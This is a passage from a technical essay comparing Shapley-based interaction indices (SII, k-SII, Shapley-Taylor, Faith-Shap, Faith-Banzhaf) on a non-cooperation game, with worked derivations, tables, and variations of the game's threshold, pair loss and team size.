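k-SII removes the double counting from SII. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define it under the name n-Shapley values. They start from the Shapley values, add one order of interaction at a time, and correct the lower-order scores at each step. The corrections use the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence in number theory. At maximum order 2, only the number −1/2 is needed:

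- The score of a pair is its SII.
- The score of player i is its Shapley value minus half the sum of SII(i, j) over all other players j.

The half of a pair's interaction included in each member's Shapley value must be subtracted, because the pair now has its own score.

In the non-cooperation game, each person has a Shapley value of 1 − 5p and belongs to ten pairs, each with an SII of −p + 0.1. The single score is therefore

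1 − 5p − (10/2) × (−p + 0.1) = 1 − 5p + 5p − 0.5 = 0.5.

The correction removes the effect of the quarrels, as it should, and the score is 0.5 for either value of p. The score is 0.5 rather than 1 because the threshold adds 0.1 to each pair's SII, and the correction subtracts half of that from each player for each of their ten pairs. The totals are now correct: 11 × 0.5 + 55 × 0 = 5.5 at p = 0.1, and 11 × 0.5 − 55 × 0.1 = 0 at p = 0.2.

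Tsai and colleagues left k-SII out of their comparison, although Dhamdhere and colleagues had suggested the same correction at order 2 in 2020 as a natural way to get single scores from SII. Bordt and von Luxburg trace the order-2 version to work by Lundberg and others in the same year. Including k-SII would have made the Shapley-based alternatives look somewhat better. At p = 0.2, it gives 0.5 per person and −0.1 per pair, both with the right sign but half the expected size. At p = 0.1, it gives 0.5 per person and 0 per pair, as if nobody quarrelled.

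Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) offer a further argument for SII and k-SII in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, where they prove that the pairwise SII solves a weighted least-squares problem. Its pair scores are the ones that best correct the errors made by predicting each coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' Shapley values. The correction for a coalition is minus half the sum of the scores of all pairs with exactly one member in it. Coalitions of one player and of all but one have weights that tend to infinity, so their errors take priority over those of middle-sized coalitions.

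This gives another explanation of the zero at p = 0.1. The Shapley values predict 0.5 for a person alone, who earns 0, and 5 for a team of ten, which earns 5.5, so the two errors are equal and opposite. Both coalitions split ten pairs, so any pair score changes both predictions by the same amount, and the best compromise is a score of zero. SII is optimal for a criterion that gives priority to the very small coalitions where the threshold operates. A user who cares about teams of five or six has little reason to adopt that criterion, since at p = 0.1 the k-SII scores predict 3 for a team of six, which earns 4.5.

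### The Shapley-Taylor index

At maximum order 2, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each player its payoff alone, v(i) − v(∅), and gives each pair

(2/d) × sum over T of (pair effect in the context T) / C(d − 1, |T|),

where C(d − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| players from d − 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues again describe a random order, this time without fusing anyone. The context for i and j consists of the players who come before both of them. It is empty whenever i or j comes first, which has a probability of 2/11. It contains exactly one person if somebody else comes first and i or j comes second, which has a probability of 9/11 × 2/10 = 9/55. Small contexts are thus more likely than under SII.

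In the non-cooperation game, each single score is 0. Each pair score is −p + 2 × 2/11 − 9/55 = 0.2 − p, or 2/(d − 1) − p in general, which is 0.1 at p = 0.1 and 0 at p = 0.2. Efficiency gives the same figures more quickly. Since the single scores are all 0, the 55 pairs must share the full team's payoff equally, so each gets 5.5/55 = 0.1 at p = 0.1 and 0/55 = 0 at p = 0.2.

The index is therefore zero for every person and every pair at p = 0.2. Tsai and colleagues point out that these scores do not reflect what teams of two to ten people earn. A team of five earns 3, but the scores would be the same if no team ever earned anything. This is a serious defect in a description of the game, whatever a person's score ought to be.

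The index is based on the interaction distribution axiom, which requires that in the unanimity game of a set T, every smaller group inside T scores zero if its size is below the maximum order. At order 2, single players therefore get no share of an interaction among two or more players. By symmetry and efficiency, the pairs inside T share the whole payoff equally.

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted the single-player scores in the Shapley-Taylor index to reflect only what players do alone, and the pair scores to include the higher-order interactions that the index does not list separately. SII, by contrast, gives each pair in a set T 1/(t − 1) of the payoff when the game pays only if all t players in T take part. If all 11 players are needed to produce a payoff of 1, the 55 Shapley-Taylor pair scores add up to 1, while the 55 SII pair scores add up to 5.5.

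They concede that the highest-order scores become "reductive" because they mix interactions of different sizes. In the non-cooperation game at p = 0.1, a pair's own Möbius coefficient is 1.9, but adding its shares of larger groups' coefficients lowers its score to 0.1. Raising the maximum order would reduce the mixing but lengthen the explanation.

Still, the scores at p = 0.1 have a sensible interpretation. A person alone produces nothing, so 0 correctly describes what one person can do without help. Tsai and colleagues grant that zero "might seem" a good value for this reason, but they want a score that also reflects contributions to larger teams. The positive pair score reflects the fact that two people who earn nothing separately earn 1.9 together, and it would be odd to call that harmful cooperation.

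At p = 0.2 this defence is weaker. Two people are still needed, and together they still earn 1.8, but the pair score is now zero. Meeting the threshold adds 0.2 to the score and the quarrel subtracts 0.2, so a reader cannot recover either number from the total.

### How the averages differ

| Index | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Sum of all 66 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 | Sum of all 66 |
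|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | −0.1 | −5.5 |
| Banzhaf | 0.509 | −0.114 | −0.66 | 0.009 | −0.214 | −11.66 |
| k-SII | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three sets of pair scores are easier to compare if one imagines that each of the other nine people turns up independently with probability x. The expected pair effect is then

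−p + 2(1 − x)^9 − 9x(1 − x)^8,

where (1 − x)^9 is the probability that nobody else comes and 9x(1 − x)^8 is the probability that exactly one other person does. Roubens and Grabisch show that SII is the plain average of this quantity over all x from 0 to 1, and that the Banzhaf interaction index is its value at x = 1/2. For the Shapley-Taylor index, Dhamdhere and colleagues derive an average with weight 2(1 − x), which favors low attendance.

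The threshold's part of the expression is 2 at x = 0 and about 0.39 at x = 0.1. It reaches zero at x = 2/11, falls to about −0.08 near x = 0.27, and is −0.014 at x = 1/2. A pair therefore seems to cooperate well when x is small and very few other players are present, and to lose about p when x is reasonably large. SII and the Shapley-Taylor index include enough of the low range of x to cancel or reverse the loss at p = 0.1, while the Banzhaf interaction index uses only x = 1/2, where the threshold has little effect.

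## Interaction scores from fitting a quadratic formula

SII, k-SII, the Banzhaf interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index get their pair scores by averaging pair effects. For their own two indices, Tsai and colleagues instead treat the scores as coefficients in a formula that predicts the payoff of every coalition. They choose the scores that make the predictions as accurate as possible.

### The Shapley value as a best linear fit

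The idea already works for single players. Suppose one predicts a coalition's payoff by adding up one score per member. With d scores and 2^d payoffs, the predictions usually cannot all be right, so one looks for the scores that minimize

sum over coalitions S of μ(S) × [v(S) − sum of the scores of the players in S]²,

where the weight μ(S) sets how much an error on S counts. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, trace the main results. Charnes and others showed in 1988 that the Shapley value solves this problem for one particular set of weights, if the scores must also add up to the payoff of the full group. Hammer and Holzman later showed that equal weights, with a free constant and no condition on the total, give the Banzhaf value. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) states the weights for the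 Shapley value as

μ(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)].

KernelSHAP solves the same problem on a sample of coalitions. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to estimate Shapley values.

In the review "not very good", the Shapley values are −49, 6 and 11. Adding the values for each word gives −38 for "not good", close to the actual −40, but 17 for "very good", which actually gets 60. With three players, all six coalitions between the empty and the full one have equal weight, and their squared errors add up to 5,340. Any change to the scores that keeps their total at −32 raises this sum. For example, −48, 6 and 10 give 5,344. The Shapley values therefore give the best linear formula for the review, but it still fits poorly because adding word scores cannot reproduce the effect of "not" on "good".

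### Adding pairs to the formula

A quadratic formula adds a score for each pair:

prediction for S = constant + scores of the players in S + scores of the pairs in S.

(It is quadratic because, if x_i is 1 when player i is present and 0 otherwise, the score of i and j is multiplied by x_i × x_j.) Tsai and colleagues use the name Faith-Interaction index for any index that minimizes the weighted squared error of such a formula. "Faith" is short for faithfulness to the payoffs. They single out two of these indices:

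- Faith-Shap uses the Shapley weights above and must match the payoffs of the empty and full groups exactly. The constant is therefore zero in a game where the empty coalition earns nothing, and the scores satisfy efficiency.
- Faith-Banzhaf gives all 2^d coalitions the same weight and doesn't have to match any payoff exactly. Its constant is usually not zero.

For the review, the Faith-Shap scores predict −42 for "not good" and 58 for "very good". All six predictions are off by exactly 2, and the squared errors add up to 24. The Shapley-Taylor scores get the single words exactly right and miss each pair of words by 4, for a total of 48. (With three players, k-SII gives the same scores as Faith-Shap. The two differ from four players on.)

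### The uniqueness theorems

Tsai and colleagues work out how far the axioms narrow the choice of weighting. Every weighted fit satisfies linearity. Symmetry holds exactly when the weights depend only on coalition size, and efficiency holds exactly when the fit has to match the game's values for the empty and full coalitions. Among weightings that are finite everywhere, requiring both symmetry and the dummy axiom leaves only two free numbers: the share of the total weight on coalitions that contain a given player, and the share on coalitions that contain a given pair.

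This leads to two theorems. Faith-Shap is the only weighted fit that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. With at least three players, Faith-Banzhaf is the only weighted fit that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and generalized 2-efficiency.

The words "weighted fit" are essential in the first theorem, because the Shapley-Taylor index and k-SII satisfy the same four axioms. The conference poster by Tsai and colleagues describes Faith-Shap as the unique index that satisfies the original Shapley axioms "while being faithful polynomial approximation to the model".

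Both indices have closed formulas in terms of the Möbius coefficients. At maximum order 2 they simplify to the following, where t is the number of players in T and each sum covers the groups T of three or more players that contain the player or pair in question (for the constant, all such groups):

| Score | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | a(∅) | a(∅) + sum of (t − 1)(t − 2)/2^(t+1) × a(T) |
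| Player i | a(i) − sum of 2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] × a(T) | a(i) − sum of (t − 2)/2^(t−1) × a(T) |
| Pair i, j | a(i, j) + sum of 6/[t(t + 1)] × a(T) | a(i, j) + sum of 1/2^(t−2) × a(T) |

For t = 3, the Faith-Shap column gives −1/6 per player and 1/2 per pair, the shares used for the review's three-word coefficient.

*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) writes each Faith-Shap score as a Möbius coefficient plus a correction that involves only groups above the maximum order. If the coefficients of those larger groups are all zero, the correction is zero and the formula reproduces every payoff. The same is true of Faith-Banzhaf. Both indices therefore assign exactly 1 to each person and −p to each pair in the quadratic part of the non-cooperation game, and any departure from these scores comes from the threshold.

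The closed formulas are awkward to use by hand on this game. At p = 0.1, a pair's Faith-Shap score starts with the pair's own coefficient, 1.9. The groups of six add 108, the groups of seven subtract 94.5, and so on until nearly everything cancels. Solving the fitting problem directly is easier.

### Faith-Shap on the non-cooperation game

By symmetry, all 11 people have the same score, e, and all 55 pairs have the same score, f. The prediction for a team of s people is therefore

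e × s + f × s(s − 1)/2.

At p = 0.1, the full team earns 5.5, so 11e + 55f = 5.5 and e = 0.5 − 5f. This leaves one unknown, and the prediction becomes

0.5 × s − f × s(11 − s)/2.

At the best value of f, a small change in f must not reduce the weighted squared error. So the products of each coalition's error, its weight, and the amount its prediction moves when f changes must add up to zero. The prediction for s people moves in proportion to s(11 − s), and the combined weight of all coalitions of s people is proportional to 1/[s(11 − s)]. These factors cancel, so the errors for coalition sizes one to ten must add up to zero, with each size counted once.

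The predicted payoffs for teams of one to ten must therefore have the same total as the actual payoffs, which add up to 37.5. The numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 55, and the ten values of s(11 − s) add up to 220, so

0.5 × 55 − 110f = 37.5.

This gives f = −10/110 = −0.0909 and e = 0.5 + 0.4545 = 0.9545. At p = 0.2, the full team earns 0 and the actual payoffs for one to ten people add up to 21. Then −110f = 21, so f = −0.1909, and e is again 0.9545. nshap computes the same values.

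The same steps work for any number of players:

- Single score: 1 − 6/[d(d + 1)]
- Pair score: −p + 12/[d(d² − 1)]

With 11 people, the threshold lowers the single score by 1/22 and raises the pair score by 1/110.

Faith-Shap puts a lot of weight on people working alone, but the threshold still has little effect because the formula is not flexible enough to use that information. A coalition of one has 126 times the weight of a coalition of five, and the 11 coalitions of one have about 19% of the total weight. With both ends fixed, however, the only possible adjustment is proportional to s(11 − s), which is 10 for one person and 30 for five. Lowering the prediction for a lone person by 1 would lower the prediction for a team of five by 3, so the best compromise leaves the prediction for a lone person almost completely wrong.

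The Faith-Shap pair score is also an average of pair effects. Tsai and colleagues show that at the maximum order, the index averages the expected pair effect over attendance probabilities x, with weight 6x(1 − x) at order 2. This weight is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, whereas SII weights all x equally and the Shapley-Taylor index puts its greatest weight on x = 0. In the non-cooperation game, the empty context gets 4.5% of the weight, the nine contexts with one other person get 8.2% in total, and larger contexts get the remaining 87.3%. The threshold therefore adds 2 × 0.045 − 0.082, or about 0.009, to each pair score. Fumagalli and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had found a comparable expression for the lower-order scores.

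### Faith-Banzhaf on the non-cooperation game

Marichal and Mathonet give a result that makes Faith-Banzhaf easy to calculate. The best equal-weight formula is the only one of its degree that has the same average payoff as the game and the same Banzhaf score for every group up to the maximum order. With a constant c, this gives three conditions:

- In a quadratic formula, the pair effect is f in every context. So f must equal the Banzhaf interaction score, −p − 7/512, which is −0.1137 at p = 0.1 and −0.2137 at p = 0.2.
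- On average, five of the ten other people are present, so a person's Banzhaf value in the formula is e + 5f. In the game it is 1 − 5p + 9/1,024. This gives e = 1 + 79/1,024 = 1.0771 for both values of p.
- Each person is in half of all coalitions and each pair is in a quarter of them, so the formula's average prediction is c + 5.5e + 13.75f. The game's average payoff is 4.1196 at p = 0.1, which gives c = −0.2417. The constant is the same at p = 0.2.

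Tsai and colleagues report a constant of −0.24, so the fitted formula predicts that an empty team loses about a quarter of a unit. This makes no sense in the game itself, but the empty team is only one of 2,048 coalitions, and the formula can be wrong about it if that improves the predictions for larger teams.

### Rebuilding the payoffs

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices by adding up the scores of all the people and pairs in a coalition and plotting the sum against the actual payoff. The following table does this for three team sizes. (The Faith-Banzhaf row includes the constant.)

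| Index | 1 person, p = 0.1 | 5 people | 11 people | 1 person, p = 0.2 | 5 people | 11 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual payoff | 0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | 3.86 | 5.5 | 0.95 | 2.86 | 0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.84 | 4.01 | 5.35 | 0.84 | 3.01 | −0.15 |
| k-SII | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SII | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −5.5 |
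| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | 1.41 | −0.66 | 0.01 | −2.09 | −11.66 |

Faith-Shap is wrong by 0.95 for a lone person, and by no more than 0.14 for any other team size. Faith-Banzhaf also fails for a lone person and is slightly off for the empty and full teams. From two to ten people, its error is never much more than 0.1. The Shapley-Taylor index is exact for zero, one and 11 people but underestimates teams of five and six by 3 units. k-SII is exact only for the empty and full teams, and its largest error is 1.5.

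For both values of p, the root-mean-square error over all 2,048 coalitions is 0.07 for Faith-Banzhaf, 0.14 for Faith-Shap, 1.39 for k-SII and 2.77 for the Shapley-Taylor index. Faith-Banzhaf necessarily has the lowest error because it minimizes this quantity, but Faith-Shap, the other fitted index, also has a much lower error than k-SII and the Shapley-Taylor index.

The last two rows of the table are less informative than they look. Their scores were never meant to be added up in this way. For SII, the appropriate prediction is the one that k-SII gives. For the Banzhaf interaction index, Marichal and Mathonet give a formula that starts from the average payoff and measures each player's presence as a deviation from one half:

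prediction = average payoff + sum of (score of i) × (x_i − 1/2) + sum of (score of i, j) × (x_i − 1/2)(x_j − 1/2).

The prediction for a team of five at p = 0.1 starts from the average payoff, 4.12. Five people is half a person below the average attendance of 5.5, so the single scores contribute −0.5 × 0.509 = −0.25. In the last sum, a pair counts +1/4 if both people are present or both are absent, and −1/4 if only one is present. There are 25 pairs of the first kind and 30 of the second, so the pair scores contribute −1.25 × −0.114 = 0.14. The prediction is 4.01, the same as for Faith-Banzhaf.

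The two predictions are the same for every coalition in every game. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) expresses the relationship in terms of Fourier coefficients, which are the weights in another way of writing a game as a weighted sum of simple functions. Calculating Faith-Banzhaf uses only the coefficients of groups up to the maximum order. Once the average payoff is known, the Banzhaf interaction index therefore contains the same information about the game as Faith-Banzhaf. The prediction of −11.66 for a team that earns 0 comes from using the scores in the wrong formula. Faith-Banzhaf is still more convenient, because a reader can simply add up its scores.

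### What a fitted score means

In a good fit, the scores together predict the payoffs of many coalitions, but no single score has to equal a quantity that occurs in the game. For example, at p = 0.1, a person joining a team adds 0, 1.9, or an amount between 0.1 and 0.8, but never 0.95 or 1.08. The pair effect is 1.9, −1.1 or −0.1, but never −0.091 or −0.114.

A Faith-Shap score of 0.95 is the amount the formula credits to each person before subtracting the losses from pairs. Someone working alone is in no pairs, so 0.95 is also the formula's prediction for them, and here it is badly wrong. The payoff v(i), which the Shapley-Taylor index reports directly, is what a person can achieve alone. The fitted score is more useful for predicting how a team of four or eight will do.

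How well a set of scores fits also depends on how much each coalition counts. *SPEX* (2025), a paper on explaining language models, found that the fit of Shapley values worsened as the number of features grew, and describes them as efficient but not faithful. But when coalitions are weighted by the Shapley kernel, Shapley values are the best linear fit among scores that add up to the right total.

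Fumagalli and colleagues prove in *PolySHAP* that a player's Shapley value equals its single Faith-Shap score plus half of each of its pair scores. At p = 0.1 this gives 0.9545 − 10 × 0.0909/2 = 0.5, and at p = 0.2 it gives 0. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains the result geometrically. The Shapley value is the projection of the game onto the linear formulas with the right total, and the quadratic fit is a projection onto a larger space that contains them.

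However, this is not a reason to prefer Faith-Shap to other efficient indices. Bordt and von Luxburg show that sharing interactions equally among their members also turns k-SII back into the Shapley value, and the Shapley-Taylor scores pass the same check, since 0 + 10 × 0.1/2 = 0.5. Any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency must pass it, because sharing its pair scores equally gives a single-player score that satisfies the same axioms. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

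### Changing the maximum order

Fumagalli and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *KernelSHAP-IQ*: the Faith-Shap solution depends on the maximum order, which complicates the relationship between explanations of different orders. SII scores stay the same when the maximum order changes. Faith-Shap fits all its scores jointly, so adding larger groups can change every score. (k-SII also adjusts its lower-order scores, but by a fixed rule based on SII.)

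The effect is large in the non-cooperation game. Each person's Faith-Shap score at p = 0.1 is 0.5 at maximum order 1 and 0.955 at order 2. One can calculate the scores at order 3 in the same way, by fitting a cubic formula:

| Scored group, p = 0.1 | Faith-Shap, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 3 | Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | Faith-Banzhaf, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.955 | 0.797 | 1.077 | 1.297 |
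| Pair | −0.091 | 0.003 | −0.114 | −0.202 |
| Group of three | | −0.021 | | 0.020 |

At order 3, the Faith-Shap pair score is slightly positive, and the Faith-Banzhaf pair score is about twice the loss that each pair causes. The more flexible cubic formulas can reproduce more of the threshold, so they fit the payoffs better than the quadratic ones under their own weights, but their scores are further from the 1 and −p that Tsai and colleagues expected. At order 11, the formula reproduces every payoff, and both indices return the Möbius coefficients, which are 0 for each person and 1.9 for each pair. The close match with the expected scores at order 2 therefore depends on the quadratic formula being too simple to describe what happens when someone works alone.

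## Which part of the game separates the methods

The non-cooperation game combines a threshold rule about working alone, a loss p for each pair, and a team of 11 people. Changing one at a time shows where the indices' disagreement comes from. Tsai and colleagues published scores only for 11 people and two values of p, always with the threshold, so the scores below for other versions are new calculations from the formulas already given. Readers can check them with nshap, where p is a variable, the number of players is the length of the data point, and the threshold is one condition in the payoff function.

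### Removing the threshold

If a person working alone earns 1 instead of 0, only the quadratic part of the game remains and the pair effect is −p in every context, so every index gives each pair exactly −p. Shapley-Taylor, k-SII, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf also give each person exactly 1. All four therefore return the scores that Tsai and colleagues expected, so non-cooperation alone does not separate them.

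SII and the Banzhaf interaction index still give each person 1 − 5p because they count pair losses twice, as they would in any game with pair losses.

The agreement on pairs follows from a general theorem. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has no interactions among more than n features, then k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of maximum order n are equal. For a trained model, the theorem also restricts how one replaces the missing features. Dhamdhere and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that SII and Shapley-Taylor give the same pair scores when no term involves more than two features.

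Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, explain why. What defines a linear index is how it divides the Möbius coefficient of each group. The following table gives the share that goes to each pair inside a group at maximum order 2. (k-SII has the same pair scores as SII, and Faith-Banzhaf the same as the Banzhaf interaction index.)

| People in the group | SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf |
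|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/10 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/10 | 1/55 | 1/22 | 1/512 |

The indices differ only in how they treat the coefficients of groups of three or more. In the non-cooperation game, all of these coefficients come from the threshold, so only the threshold can make the indices score pairs differently.

A game with quarrels and no threshold can still reveal flaws in some methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe an index called Recursive Shapley, which applies the Shapley value twice. It gives a pair only half of the pair's coefficient and gives each member a quarter. With 11 people, p = 0.1 and no threshold, it would score each pair −0.05 and each person 0.75. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this split a disadvantage and offer a corrected version. None of the indices Tsai and colleagues compared has this fault in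 its pair scores.

### The weight on very small contexts

The threshold's effect on a pair score is twice an index's weight on the empty context, minus its total weight on contexts with one other person. With 11 people, the weights for all the indices are:

| Index | No others | One other | Added to −p by the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII and k-SII | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.182 | 0.164 | 0.200 |
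| Faith-Shap | 0.045 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf | 0.002 | 0.018 | −0.014 |

Each pair score in the original comparison is the last column's entry minus p, so the methods disagree on pairs only because of these two weights.

Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf indices come close to −p for different reasons. The Banzhaf indices put only 2% of their weight on these ten contexts. Faith-Shap puts nearly 13% there, not far below SII's 20%, but its weights almost cancel the threshold's effect. For exact cancellation, the total weight on contexts with one other person must be twice the weight on the context with nobody else. The ratio is 1.8 for Faith-Shap, 1 for SII and 0.9 for Shapley-Taylor.

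Naudot and colleagues describe the weights behind single-player scores as an assumption about which coalitions are likely or relevant, and the same applies to pairs. The choice of weights probably matters for trained networks too. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured pair effects separately for each context size in image, language and point-cloud models. The effects were strong in small and large contexts and weakest in medium-sized ones, which Faith-Shap weights most heavily.

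### Weakening or raising the threshold

If a person alone earns half a unit instead of nothing, the threshold has half the effect on every score. At p = 0.1, each pair's SII score then falls from 0 to −0.05, and its Shapley-Taylor score falls from 0.1 to 0.

One can also require more people for the task. Suppose that every team below some minimum size earns nothing, and that larger teams earn what they did before. With 11 people and p = 0.1, the pair scores are:

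| Fewest people needed | SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no threshold) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 (original game) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.091 | −0.114 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.074 | −0.184 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.049 | −0.295 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.018 | −0.255 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.073 |

SII and Shapley-Taylor don't change after the second row. With interchangeable players, SII depends only on what the first and last arrivals add. For Shapley-Taylor, a person alone still earns nothing and the pairs still share the full team's 5.5. Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf indices also use the payoffs of the teams in between, so they change as the minimum team size rises. When the task needs three people, the Banzhaf pair score is almost twice the loss from a quarrel. When it needs six, no index gives a negative score, although each pair in a working team still lowers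 the payoff by 0.1.

Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf indices therefore do well in the original game only because its threshold affects just the people who work alone. They give little weight to an exception at the smallest team size, or nearly cancel it, but their scores change considerably when the exception reaches medium-sized teams.

Tsai and colleagues' second example also makes an exception for a person acting alone. Up to 11 family members can each build a wind turbine. Each turbine earns 3 units, and building x turbines costs x + 2 log(x + 1), but a member acting alone pays nothing because the family already owns one turbine. The cost of each extra turbine falls as more members join, so Tsai and colleagues expected positive pair scores. Faith-Shap gives 0.07 and the Banzhaf indices give 0.09, but SII gives −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor gives −0.29.

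If a lone member has to pay the normal cost of 2.39, the pair scores are all positive: 0.12 for SII, 0.19 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.09 for Faith-Shap and 0.06 for the Banzhaf indices. (The paper's payoff formula has the wrong sign before the logarithm, but its scores match the cost in the story.) Here too, the indices disagree about the sign only because of a special rule for one person. This time the rule favors the lone person, so it lowers the SII and Shapley-Taylor scores instead of raising them.

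### Changing the loss per pair

Every pair score in the non-cooperation game is −p plus a constant that depends on the index and the number of players. Changing p therefore moves all the pair scores by the same amount. With 11 players, the Shapley-Taylor pair score is always 0.1 above the SII score and about 0.19 above the Faith-Shap score. The single scores of Shapley-Taylor, k-SII, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf do not depend on p.

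However, p does determine which scores are above zero and which are below.

| Index | Pair score is positive when p is below | With 11 people |
|---|---|---|
| SII and k-SII | 1/(d − 1) | 0.1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2/(d − 1) | 0.2 |
| Faith-Shap | 12/[d(d² − 1)] | 0.009 |
| Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf | (4 − d)/2^(d−2) | never positive |

The limits for SII and Shapley-Taylor are the two values of p in the original test, so each index gives a pair score of exactly zero at one of them.

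Other values of p would have given a different impression of the same indices:

| p | SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.009 | −0.014 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.041 | −0.064 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.141 | −0.164 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.291 | −0.314 |

At p = 0.3, all the indices give pairs a negative score, so comparing signs would not reveal any errors. At p = 0, all players cooperate, but the Banzhaf indices still give each pair a slightly negative score. The errors are the same size in every row, so the distance from −p is a more consistent measure than the sign.

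### Changing the number of players

The number of players affects the pair scores more unevenly. At p = 0.1, with the original threshold, they are:

| People | SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.225 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.091 | −0.114 |
| 21 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.099 | −0.100 |
| 101 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.100 | −0.100 |

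With three people, a pair has only two contexts, and the threshold affects both. The pair effect is 1.9 when the third person is absent and −1.1 when that person is present. SII, Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf indices weight the two contexts equally and get 0.4. Shapley-Taylor gives two thirds of the weight to the context without the third person and gets 0.9. Because the threshold affects both contexts, no index can return −0.1 by giving most of its weight to unaffected ones.

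With five people, Faith-Shap gives each pair a score of exactly zero, as SII does with 11 people. The Banzhaf indices have the expected sign but are more than twice the expected size. In a five-person version of the test, Faith-Shap would therefore have appeared to miss the quarrels.

As the number of players grows, every pair score approaches −p. The single scores do not all approach 1:

| People | Shapley-Taylor | k-SII | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
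|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.955 | 1.077 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Shapley-Taylor's single score stays at zero for any number of players because a person alone earns nothing. For k-SII, the error in each pair score shrinks to 1/(d − 1) in a game with d players, but each person belongs to d − 1 pairs, so the correction always removes 0.5.

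Small errors in the pair scores also add up when one uses them to predict payoffs. A team of 50 contains 1,225 pairs, so pair scores that differ from −0.1 by only 0.01 or 0.02, such as −0.09 and −0.08, can shift the prediction considerably. With 101 people, k-SII's prediction for a team of 50 is 12.75 units too low, Shapley-Taylor's is 25.5 units too low, and Faith-Shap's is about 0.015 units too low.

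These comparisons hold p fixed while the team grows, so each person has more quarrels, and at p = 0.1 the full team of 101 loses 404 units. One could instead reduce p as people join, so that the total loss across one person's pairs, p(d − 1), stays the same. If that total is 1, as in the original game at p = 0.1, SII gives each pair zero for any team size. If it is 2, as in the original game at p = 0.2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair zero for any team size. Under this scaling, only Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf indices get closer to −p, relative to the size of p, as the team grows.

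## How the expected answer is chosen

So far, a score in the non-cooperation game has counted as accurate if it was close to 1 for a person or −p for a pair. The payoffs alone do not determine these values. Tsai and colleagues argue for them in a single paragraph, and someone who rejects a step of that argument can accept every calculation and still prefer another index.

### The argument for 1 and −p

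The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person a score of zero. Tsai and colleagues reject this score because it ignores contributions to larger coalitions, which they consider one of the reasons to use coalition games at all. For a score that includes these contributions, they find an individual effect of one "much more reasonable" and expect a pair's effect to be close to −p.

Giving weight to larger coalitions is reasonable, but it does not imply an expected answer of 1. At p = 0.1, no player adds exactly 1 by joining a team. The Shapley value, which takes every coalition into account, is 0.5, and Tsai and colleagues do not object to the Shapley value when an index scores only single players.

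Raising each person's score from 0.5 to 1 requires moving the loss from quarrels out of that score and into the pair scores. This rule is sensible when pairs have scores, since otherwise the same loss is counted twice. However, k-SII follows the rule and still gives each person 0.5, because the threshold affects its pair scores and, through them, its individual scores.

The argument therefore needs another premise, which the paragraph doesn't state: the rule that a person working alone produces nothing should not affect any score. The number 1 is what a person would produce alone if the task did not need two people. This two-person threshold is the most important fact about the game for someone deciding whether to send one person or two. One can still defend ignoring it, since it changes only 11 of the 2,048 payoffs and leaves the pair effect at −p in 502 of 512 contexts.

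The expected scores sum to 11 − 55p, which is what the full team earns. The scores of k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also sum to this amount, so efficiency is no reason to prefer 1 and −p.

### Recovering a quadratic formula with a quadratic fit

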